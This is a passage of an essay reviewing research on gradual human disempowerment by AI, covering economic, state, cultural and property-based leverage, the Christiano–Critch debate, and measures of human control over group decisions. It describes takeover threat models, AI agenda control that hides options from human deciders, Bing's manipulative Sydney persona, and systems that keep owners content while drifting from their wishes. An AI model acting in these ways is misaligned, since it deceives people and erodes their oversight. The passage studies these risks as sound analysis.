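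Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the comparison to companies as well as governments in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. Rulers with oil wells have less reason to invest in schools than rulers who live on taxes, and Drago and Laine expect anyone with powerful AI to invest in machines instead of people for a similar reason. In their account, a company might first stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior staff. They think countries can avoid this, and they want AI that makes ordinary people more economically useful and is spread widely enough that no small group controls it. Their proposal is close to Critch's hope of keeping industries that need people, but it tries to preserve people's value as workers and owners as well as customers.

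### What competition does to a good government

A government that sincerely wanted to share power might still come under pressure from rival states. In "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe study how competition between states, together with the technology of the time, can shape how states organize themselves. This adds outside pressure to Garfinkel's earlier account, which was mainly about what elites and commoners within a country want from each other.

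When military strength depended on millions of willing soldiers, a government that treated its people well had an advantage in war as well as at home. If military strength came to depend on chips and electricity instead, a state that spent less on its people could spend more on chips and electricity. Its rivals would then have to copy it or become relatively weaker, whatever their voters preferred.

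It is unclear how strong this pressure is. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that international competition generally makes states larger, but makes them more centralized where states are densely packed and more decentralized elsewhere. Competition therefore doesn't always favour one kind of government, and the same could be true of competition with AI. Rich democracies also have allies, and together they might outspend a harsher rival.

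### How group decisions slip away from people

Citizens, soldiers and officials usually act through groups, such as electorates, committees and courts. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, a mathematician and a policy researcher at the research organization RAND, try to measure how far AI has displaced people from group decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision.

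Moon and Boudreaux's main concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a question if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to decide. On a five-person planning board that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people.

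AI can reduce people's control of such a board in three ways. The examples here are invented, but the mechanisms are Moon and Boudreaux's.

Automation may simply remove people from the decision. If the city gives two members' work to software and leaves three people on the board, any two of them can decide, whereas before it took three. The minimal coalitions are still all human, but there are now three instead of ten.

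The city may also keep all five people, each with a vote, and add AI systems as voting members. With two AI members, a majority is four out of seven, and only five of the 35 minimal coalitions consist entirely of people. With four AI members, a majority is five out of nine, and only one of the 126 minimal coalitions is entirely human. All five people would then have to agree to win without an AI member's vote, whereas the four AI members, voting together, would need just one person to join them.

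The third mechanism, agenda control, changes which options the board sees but not who sits on it. Suppose the board receives forty building plans and asks an AI system to pick the best three. The five members debate and vote as they always have, but they never see the other thirty-seven plans. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this the most subtle mechanism because people don't know what the system has excluded. An auditor who only counted votes would find all ten human coalitions intact. To detect the change, the auditor would have to treat the system as part of the decision or compare its three plans with the ones it rejected.

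In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux suggest using this end state to judge how close a society has come to the point of no return. This test alone can't distinguish rule by machines from an ordinary dictatorship, because one human ruler who decided everything would also meet the definition. The two differ in who or what makes up the coalition. The model therefore sharpens a distinction that the debate over the 2025 paper often blurred, between power concentrated in a few people and power that no human holds.

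Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state would be hard to leave. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back. People might no longer have the skill to take it back themselves. The systems would also be involved in so many decisions that removing them would be slow and expensive. As in Clarke's example of doctors and lawyers, deskilling makes a loss of control harder to reverse.

He suggests watching how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a system handles. The trend in any of these is more informative than a single reading. Even a trend can mislead, because overrides would become rarer whether the recommendations improved or reviewers stopped paying attention. Inserting some deliberately bad recommendations would help tell the two apart, much as airport screeners are sometimes tested with fake weapons.

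Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in important decisions, such as military ones, and regular checks on whether an organization could restore human decision-making if it had to. These measures would keep humans involved in decisions, but the model includes no reason for those humans to look after everyone else. A council of five humans with an automated army and no need for taxes would pass every test of whether humans are in charge, yet its citizens would still have good reason to worry.

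## Cultural leverage: people as the carriers of ideas

A religion, a recipe or a political slogan disappears if nobody remembers it or passes it on. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat culture, like the economy and the state, as a system that needs people. They define culture broadly, to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. Nobody runs culture, so people don't influence it the way a worker influences an employer.

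### Ideas and their hosts

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson used methods from population biology to explain how cultures change. People hold different ideas and learn many of them from one another. The ideas that people most readily adopt and pass on become more common, whether or not those ideas benefit anyone.

People learn from others because nobody could work out everything alone. Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, give the example of John Harrison, who spent 37 years building clocks accurate enough for navigation at sea, yet took most of his design from earlier clockmakers. To benefit from this shared knowledge, people have to accept most of what they see others do without checking it. Boyd and Richerson argue that this credulity also lets harmful beliefs spread, and that people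 could not give it up entirely without losing the benefit.

The harm has a limit, because an idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to run out of carriers. The Shakers, a Christian sect, practised celibacy and so depended on converts, and Boyd and Richerson cite them as a sect that failed to recruit. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a community with a very destructive practice tends to lose out to its rivals, and the practice disappears along with it.

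A practice can also die out while the people who followed it survive. People often copy neighbours who are doing better, so a community may drop a harmful custom after seeing how others live. In *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, Collins quotes the two researchers' finding that helpful behaviour can spread this way from one group to many others fairly quickly.

### Protection that nobody provides on purpose

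Unlike a strike, this protection does not need anyone to organize it. A superstition that kills its believers tends to die out even if no one argues against it. This may be the purest case of implicit alignment in the 2025 paper. People also steer culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and content moderation.

The printing press and television left the protection in place, because an idea still spread only if people took it up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thinking in every role it plays in culture. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe how far machines had already taken on those roles. AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, played a move that it estimated a human had a 1-in-10,000 chance of playing. Chatbots teach students and summarize documents,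 and recommendation systems influence which songs, books and people their users discover.

An invented cult shows what could change. Each year, every 100 followers recruit 10 new ones, while 30 leave or die because the cult is so harmful. The cult shrinks by a fifth a year, and 5,000 followers become fewer than 600 within ten years. Now suppose chatbots recruit another 1,000 people a year, however many human followers remain. The number of followers settles at

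followers = m / (d − b)

where m is the number of people machines recruit each year, d is the share of followers the cult loses and b is the share they recruit themselves. Here that is 1,000 / (0.30 − 0.10), or 5,000. The cult harms each follower as much as before, but the harm no longer makes it die out.

The cult now depends on new recruits and on the chatbots' owner, who still has to pay for them. If the owner lost interest, the old limit would return, unless the AI systems could earn the money to keep themselves running, as the companies do in Critch's production web.

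### Selection and speed

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could make culture worse for people. It could change which ideas succeed, by favouring those that machines easily understand and reproduce or that benefit AI systems. It could also speed up cultural change, which they consider dangerous even if human tastes still decide what succeeds. AI could test huge numbers of messages and keep the ones that best exploit human weaknesses, producing more compelling conspiracy theories, for example. People would have less time to develop what the researchers call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness of spam they slowly learned.

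Suppose a society takes five years to learn to resist each new kind of manipulation. If a new kind appears every ten years, the number people haven't yet learned to resist averages 0.5. If five appear every year, it averages 25. AI could also help people recognize manipulation, and if it cut the learning time to about five weeks, the average would fall back to 0.5. The result depends on whether manipulation or learning speeds up more, and the 2025 paper doesn't estimate either.

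Only the change in selection involves a loss of leverage. Even if ideas still depended on people to carry them, people could encounter harmful ideas faster than they can learn to resist them.

### Sydney

The paper's example of selection by machines is Sydney, a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so descriptions of Sydney entered the text that developers use to train new models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They call Sydney an early example of a cultural strain that spreads because machines can easily represent and reproduce it, but say the actual harms are small.

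Sydney shows that a pattern can pass from one company's AI to another's without anyone intending it, but not that it can do so without people. Users and journalists spread the story because they found it funny or alarming. People have also suppressed the pattern, at least in the versions customers see, since AI companies now usually modify their products to keep Sydney from reappearing.

### How much of the web machines write

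If machines were replacing people as carriers of ideas, one early sign would be the amount of text machines write. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the public web between January 2019 and August 2026. They used two AI-text detectors and corrected for their errors, partly by checking how often the detectors falsely flagged pages from before 2022. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

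AI text is most common in the least connected part of the web, which includes small businesses and personal sites, where it appeared on 27.5 percent of pages. It appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the most connected part, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9 percent, mostly at small local papers. Another study they cite found that AI's share of newly published English-language articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. AI's share of the whole web can still be rising, as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

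These counts are the closest available evidence of displacement, but they are weak. They include pages that a person wrote and AI only edited. For example, the owner of a dog-walking service who asks a chatbot to improve her website still decides what the site is for. The counts also don't measure whether anyone reads the pages.

Machines would fully replace human carriers only if ideas passed from one AI system to another and affected what those systems did, with no person in between. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that groups of AI agents meet the conditions for cultural evolution, partly because they run on different models and receive different instructions. But it studies agents in a simulated game, so it can't show how often ideas spread this way in the real world.

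### Machine phrasing in human language

Chatbots overuse certain words, so researchers can track the spread of these words in human language. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news writing from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Use of these words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, with an average rise of 15.1 percent, while use of matched ordinary words fell by 4.5 percent. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, had been processed by a language model.

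The effect varies with how people write. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, examined 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. The use of 56 words that chatbots overuse rose about 29 percent on the third of sites where people edited answers least, and did not change on the third where they edited most. The difference correlated with how often people revised their own answers. Liu could not observe who used a chatbot, so careful writers may have used chatbots less.

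A written word may come straight from a chatbot, so speech is a better test of whether people have absorbed it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for chatbot words in unscripted podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). They have since extended the study to April 2026, and it now covers 737,083 hours of conversation. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they used other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release.

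Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology podcast episodes than expected. The rise was smaller in most other categories, and there was none in sports podcasts. Its use began to fall around mid-2024, as people came to recognize it as a sign of AI and OpenAI released a model that used it less. In science and technology podcasts, it ended up 15 percent below the expected level. The increases in "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" lasted.

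Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". When participants later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used the word it had favoured 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's word choices.

These studies measure influence over human carriers, since people were still doing the talking on the podcasts. The fall of "delve" may also be an example of the antibodies that Kulveit and his co-authors have in mind, but it took about a year and a half to begin. People can develop this resistance only to something they notice, and almost no one in the experiment noticed anything.

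The words chatbots overuse may have originated with people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports evidence that the overuse comes from training in which people rate a model's answers. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) points out that such habits may reflect real human preferences, but not those of the people who use the product. Chatbots could then be repeating the taste of a small group of raters to hundreds of millions of people, even though the machines appear to be selecting the words.

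### Persuasion

Chatbots can also change what people believe. In the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

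The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat unrelated to politics. AI shifted it 4.6 points more.

AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants largely could not tell which claims were false.

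In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A campaign would therefore have to keep repeating its message, which chatbots could do more cheaply than people.

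The donation result suggests that AI could replace people who spread a message for a living, but the charity still needs donors and a political campaign still needs voters. The experiments mostly show that AI can influence people, and they provide no evidence that ideas can now spread without people.

### How much protection do human hosts provide?

People still discard many ideas that machines offer them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes an experiment in which people copied an AI system's better but unintuitive solution, which later learners did not adopt. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), machine-discovered strategies lasted when people could learn them and see that they worked. Professional Go players met both conditions. Their decisions barely improved between 1950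 and 2016, according to Brinkmann and colleagues, but improved suddenly after AlphaGo, partly because players began inventing new moves of their own.

People also choose much of the AI content they consume. Brinkmann and colleagues note that researchers who study "filter bubbles" once treated algorithms as the decisive influence on what people see online, but now give more weight to users' own choices. People choose between chatbots too, and a company that makes an unpleasant one may lose customers. This protection depends on people having money to spend or attention that somebody wants to buy, and on their choosing well. What holds people's attention is not always what they would prefer on reflection.

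The older protection, that ideologies need human hosts, was never very strong. Chinese families crippled their daughters for centuries by binding their feet, because it improved the girls' chances of marriage. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that harmful practices can persist, and say the most persistent ones usually bring some benefit too. An ideology can also harm outsiders. The Nazis killed millions of people who never believed in Nazism, and other countries had to defeat them in a war. The need for hosts does little to protect an ideology's victims, and may protect its followers only after many of them have died.

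Some sociobiologists have argued for a much stronger limit. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, describes their argument that natural selection would have altered or destroyed the human capacity for culture if culture tended to make people less likely to survive and reproduce. Even if that is right, genetic change takes many generations, so it could not protect people from AI that changes culture within years.

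AI would therefore remove less everyday protection than the paper's argument might suggest. But an ideology that needs people to spread it cannot destroy all its followers and go on spreading. AI could remove that limit, which matters a great deal for human survival.

### Why culture fits the leverage account least well

People can't bargain with ideas the way strikers bargain with an employer for higher pay, because ideas have nothing to offer in return. In culture, they can bargain only with organizations such as film studios, newspapers and social networks. Their leverage over these organizations is economic, since it comes from withholding work, money or attention.

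Many of the cultural harms in the 2025 paper also depend on someone still needing people. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI companions with limitless patience, content far more addictive than today's social media, and systems that exploit human energy for their own goals. Nobody would build an addictive feed unless they wanted human attention. Its users could still withhold that attention, but they might no longer be able to judge when to do so. The manipulated customers in Christiano's scenario were in a similar position.

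Weakened judgement of this kind is close to enfeeblement but can differ from it. In the persuasion experiments, the persuader could produce claims faster than participants could check them, but the participants lost no ability in 14 minutes. Someone who lets a chatbot weigh every argument for years might lose the ability to do it alone, which would be enfeeblement in the ordinary sense. Some researchers have begun to study users who hand personal decisions to chatbots.

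*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) raises a more basic objection to Darwinian theories of culture, including Boyd and Richerson's. It argues that these theories treat people as passive transmitters of ready-made ideas, when the most important changes happen as people think ideas through. If so, people who let AI do their thinking would give up both their role as hosts for ideas and their main way of improving the ideas they inherit.

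The leverage account fits better at the extreme, where AI systems make culture mainly for one another, people can no longer follow it, and ideas would not need human carriers. But ideas that circulate only among machines can harm people only through what the machines do, such as running companies or ministries, so the harm would come through the economy or the state. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) attributes to Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans the rival view that large models resemble markets, bureaucracies and the printing press more than they resemble intelligent agents. On that view, AI remains a medium between people, and it matters most who controls it.

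As a milder case, Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. A culture can therefore keep its skills and its carriers and still be marginal. But these peoples lost much of their influence when settlers and governments took their land and political power, so the example supports the idea that cultural influence follows economic and political power more than the idea that culture is a separate source of leverage.

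Culture also changes what people want. Workers who lose their wages know that something has gone wrong, but people whose culture has reshaped their desires may be content with the result. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but argue that we can still compare how different cultures affect human welfare. Making that comparison requires independent judgement, which people may be losing.

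## Can people keep control once they are no longer needed?

If people owned the machines, made the laws and had AI systems that worked faithfully for them, they might keep control without being useful to anyone. A retired landlord does no work for her tenants, yet they pay her rent, and a court will help her collect it if they stop. This is the strongest objection to the argument that institutions serve people partly because institutions need them. If the objection is right, gradual disempowerment is mostly a side effect of AI that disobeys its owners, which alignment researchers were already trying to prevent.

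### Why would a loyal company abandon its owners?

Christiano raised this objection in 2021, in the comments under Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In Critch's production web scenario, automated companies eventually use up the resources people need to live, and Christiano could not see how their shareholders would fare so badly. He accepted that competition makes companies produce and reinvest as efficiently as they can, but argued that this doesn't explain how the resulting wealth is used. In his view, a company whose AI served its shareholders would automate just as fast and join the same network of trades. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other companies worked to build factories. If it saw disaster coming, its automated chief executive could explain the danger to the board.

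Critch answered that by then the board would have told the system serving as chief executive to stop checking in. At first the two meet regularly, and the board's corrections keep the system close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system, which follows its instructions throughout, may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law doesn't help.

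Critch also thought of alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself 10,000 times leaves about 0.37, and a million times leaves practically nothing, whereas 1 would stay at 1. The comparison assumes that nothing corrects the errors along the way. Critch allowed that a nearly aligned system might tend to correct itself, but doubted this would work unless it started out very close to full alignment.

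Christiano did not think this was a matter of degree. He said a system that keeps its owner happy day to day while drifting from what the owner wants is a "paradigm example of being misaligned". To this extent, the two men were describing the same failure and disagreeing about what to call it. But the label affects what researchers should do. Critch wanted newcomers to work on bargaining and cooperation between companies and countries, while Christiano thought work on alignment was the easiest way to make progress.

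Another commenter guessed that they had different ideas of how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, skipping it is a small lapse that competition encourages and rules could prevent. If a check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the problem is technical, and an agreement between boards would not solve it.

Christiano and Critch both thought that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining, that keeping people alive would cost a rich machine economy very little in the long run, and that better alignment and better cooperation would each help. They disagreed about how much a company or country gives up during the race itself by continuing to look after people.

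Christiano thought people who save slightly less than others give up almost nothing. He imagined an investor who saves 95 percent of her income in a world where the average is 99 percent. He said her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (With steady compounding, it would fall by closer to a third, which helps his case.) Taxes and wars routinely move far more wealth than that.

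Critch thought the early advantage could be much larger. He imagined two countries whose cultures both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction comes to care only about efficiency and makes the country more productive, but too gradually for its leaders to call a meeting about it. The other country falls behind and lets a similar faction grow. Christiano asked why such a faction would beat people who cared about human welfare but invested just as hard. Critch replied that groups with one simple aim cooperate more easily, so the two factions might work together against both host cultures.

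That reply is the weakest part of Critch's case. Christiano pointed out that an American company would lose money by giving its methods to Chinese competitors, so competition selects against the cooperation that Critch's argument requires. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but two companies that cared about people could make the same deal. He is more convincing when he claims only that boards facing competition will take risks with oversight that they would not otherwise take, and that shareholders may discover too late what control they gave up.

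Carl Shulman, who had criticized Christiano's 2019 scenario, took Christiano's side here. He argued that a handful of governments could stop such a race. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of more than $40 trillion a year, and these governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. As long as their AI advisers did not lie, leaders would learn that they and everyone else were about to die. Shulman expected them to respond as they have to the danger of nuclear war rather than as they have to climate change. He conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the danger. Critch still thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of a race between cultures that ends in extinction.

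Shulman's argument is persuasive about extinction because every leader wants to avoid it. It is much less persuasive about citizens losing influence, because some presidents would be glad to hear from an honest adviser that citizens will soon have no means of opposing the government.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Part of Christiano's confidence comes from an idea he had set out two years earlier in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). He supposes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use a matching strategy and gain about as much. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player has no winning strategy in some games where an extra move can never hurt, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

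Suppose an unaligned AI discovers that the fastest way to grow rich is to buy deserts and cover them with solar panels. People can do the same if they have AI systems that are just as capable and on their side. If they begin with 90 percent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 90 percent, even if they are useful to no one and didn't think of the plan themselves. Christiano has in mind flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which people could later use for whatever they decide they want.

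Christiano offered this as an assumption that other arguments could use, and much of the essay covers ways it might be false. Alignment may be difficult, so AI that serves people may be less capable than AI that doesn't. People are physically fragile, and an enemy can threaten their food and air, which machines don't need. They may also be easier to manipulate. An unaligned AI may accept risks to the world that people would refuse. And people who care less than their rivals about the distant future will have less influence over it, though Christiano expected them to lose influence this way only once. In the discussion he added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they thought it was a good idea at the time.

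Wei Dai argued in the comments that human error threatened the whole scheme. An AI that defers to its user will go along with the user's mistakes, and one common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. A rival AI that answers to nobody would not have this problem. Christiano replied that deferring to people need not mean carrying out narrow orders such as starting a car company. A user could ask the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control of it.

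Wei Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano's earlier writing about safe AI had described systems with much smaller goals, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected Christiano of relying on the small goals when he argued that such AI would be safe and on the large ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano said that the systems with small goals were only steps in training the more capable AI he had in mind. Even so, a user who gives the larger instruction has to trust the AI's judgement of what staying in control means. Unless the alignment is very good, a user who can't follow what the AI is doing with her money is in much the same position as the deceived investors in Christiano's scenario.

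### How fast a share can shrink

How much a small disadvantage matters depends on how long it lasts. In an invented example, people own 90 percent of the world's capital, and funds that machines run for their own purposes own the other 10 percent. Both grow, but the machine-run funds grow faster. People's share falls to half after

years = ln(9) / gap

where the gap is the difference between the two annual growth rates, and ln(9), the natural logarithm of the original nine-to-one ratio, is about 2.2.

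| Gap in annual growth | Years until people own half | Years until people own a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 2,200 | 4,400 |
| 1 percentage point | 220 | 440 |
| 10 percentage points | 22 | 44 |

If machines' capital grew 1 percentage point a year faster than people's, people would have many generations to notice and respond. If it grew 10 points faster, someone who was 40 at the start would see people's share fall below half before she turned 65. She might not mind, because if people's capital grew by 5 percent a year and the machines' by 15, people would be three times as rich by the time their share fell to half. This is relative disempowerment, and people could not detect it from their bank statements.

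People's higher spending could hardly produce a gap of that size. At Christiano's savings rates of 95 percent for people and 99 percent for machines, the machine-run funds would have to grow more than 10^23 times larger before people's share fell from 90 percent to half. A fast decline would need another cause. People might earn worse returns than machines, lack access to the best investments, lose part of their profits to whoever manages their money, or have their property taken by force.

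### The landed aristocracy

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) expects several of these things to happen because they happened to landowners. European aristocrats were better placed than any other group to profit from the Industrial Revolution, because they held most of the capital and controlled the political system at a time when canals, railways and factories required enormous investment. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best, and in many countries they declined without being overthrown.

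Millidge's explanation begins with the shift in capital from land to factories. Land gave a fairly predictable income, while a factory could earn far more, and its owner could use the profits to build another. Many industrialists began with a small loan and soon overtook families who had owned land for centuries. Landowners could not protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because most of the growth came from new companies. Investors today have the same problem, since no index fund holds every startup.

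Landowners also lacked information. They knew what a field would yield, so they could set a rent that took nearly everything a tenant farmer produced beyond what he needed to live. But they did not know what a cotton mill on the same site would earn, so the mill owner kept much of the gain. Millidge thinks people who invest in an AI economy would be equally uninformed, and that AI agents would build up their own capital from whatever the investors failed to collect.

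These small losses compound. If newcomers capture 1 percent of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds. Millidge guesses that established owners have usually kept less than half in a round. Even if they kept exactly half each time, they would have about 3 percent left after five rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so the losses come sooner.

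His conclusion is milder than his title suggests. He thinks people would probably live much better than they do today while their share declined, that the decline could take many decades or even centuries, and that their political power would outlast their economic power.

The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats lost to other people, such as mill owners, who could keep their profits because nobody owned them. In another essay, *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano observes that machines, land and ideas differ from workers because whoever produces them can probably own and control them. If an AI system has no money of its own and works for its owner, whatever one investor fails to collect goes to another, and humanity as a whole loses nothing.

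Millidge's remedy is to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He thinks companies have little direct reason to create them, since AI that follows orders is more useful. His essay can be read as giving ownership a fair chance of protecting people, provided AI systems do not become independent. Whether or not they do, his point about managers applies, because shareholders today have little say in how companies are run, and an AI system could make all of a company's decisions without owning it.

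A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* objects that the aristocracy was never a single class with a single interest. The commenter wants to make its decline sound less troubling, and suggests that AI agents might deserve to inherit the future much as human children do. But the lack of a shared interest also helps explain why owners might fail to defend themselves. A landowner who sold a strip of land to a railway profited, even if railways hurt landowners in general. Investors might likewise profit individually from giving their AI systems more freedom.

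### Which people would be the owners?

"Humanity owns 90 percent" could be true even if most people owned nothing. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell assumes property rights stay secure and asks who would end up with the property. Today, when the rich save more, they partly undo their own advantage, because extra capital earns less while wages rise. A worker with two hands, for example, has little use for a third hammer. Once robots can swing the hammers, extra capital stays useful and no longer raises wages. Trammell expects that, without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the transition and saved the most afterwards, or to their heirs.

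Income and wealth are already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell gives American figures of 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and about 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Poorer families with wealth tend to hold it in a house, which contributes nothing to an automated economy. Most people also can't invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

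In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho warn that people with little savings when AGI arrives might be unable to support themselves afterwards. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that a locked-in ruling caste would have less reason to care about everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the optimistic version as a more unequal, static and "much richer Norway", in which everyone lives well but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. Most people would then have no influence, even though humans still owned the capital and no machine had taken control.

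Redistribution could prevent this. Trammell thinks it would be easier in that governments would no longer need to reward hard work, but harder because owners could move their capital so quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its taxes, she sends all her new investment to the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after about a decade. If it earns 100 percent, one year is enough. Trammell therefore thinks an effective tax would need international agreement, and he fears that a country that refused to join might soon outgrow all the others combined.

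He also rejects the view, which Garfinkel shares, that democracy can't survive once workers lose their economic importance. He argues that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may spread the means of destruction widely. He compares this to exercise. When work stopped keeping people fit, they could join a gym instead of going back to the fields.

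On this view, people would still have leverage, but of a more dangerous kind. Workers can limit a strike and then call it off, but a population that could release a virus would frighten everyone, including itself. The government would also have a strong excuse to watch its citizens closely and take away their means of releasing one. Trammell says only that, with some imagination, it should be possible to give people enough of this power to demand a say but not enough to wreck the world.

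### Would machines respect human property?

A deed to a house is worth something only because other people will enforce it. A commenter in the discussion of *On owning galaxies* argues that existing property could survive if AI follows its developer's written specification, roughly as it does today. The commenter defends this as one possibility among many. In the commenter's view, misaligned AI would leave nobody with anything, and AI that companies align with what is morally good might redistribute all wealth.

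Guive Assadi thinks that even self-interested AI might leave human property alone. In *The case for AI property rights*, he proposes letting AI systems own property so that they would have more to lose by rebelling. If a group of AIs then robbed humanity, each member would have reason to expect that it could be robbed next. Other AIs would stop working and investing for the same reason, leaving little for the robbers to buy. This protection could last even if people were no longer useful, provided that AIs needed a general rule against theft and the rule covered people too.

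AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses a difficult precedent: British settlers took Tasmania from its Aboriginal inhabitants and still trusted one another's deeds. A group can rob outsiders with little risk to its own property if everyone can see who belongs to the group, and the difference between a human and a machine is obvious. The best answer is that AI systems also become obsolete. A system that helps to rob its less capable predecessors has reason to worry that its successors will rob it too, since it may not know where they will draw the line. The strength of this argument depends on whether AI systems replace one another or upgrade themselves.

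The theft could also be partial. Governments have taxed and broken up large estates without destroying confidence in property generally. Machines that controlled a legislature might present similar measures against idle human owners as reform.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also want to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, but they rely on trade to prevent conflict. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* they expect both sides to gain far more from dealing with each other than from fighting. That works while people have something to sell. Once their labour is worthless, they could sell only land, minerals or whatever else they still owned, so they would need something other than trade to protect their property.

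All such proposals have a drawback described in Millidge's essay. An AI system that can own property can save and reinvest it, and may do so better than people. Giving AI systems a stake in the law could make them less likely to steal from people, but it would also let them build wealth of their own, which would reduce people's share.

### People whom nobody needs today

Young children, most pensioners and some severely disabled people do no work, so they have little leverage over employers. Rich countries still spend heavily on children's health and schooling. The treatment of all three groups is far from perfect, but it is much better than the leverage argument alone would predict.

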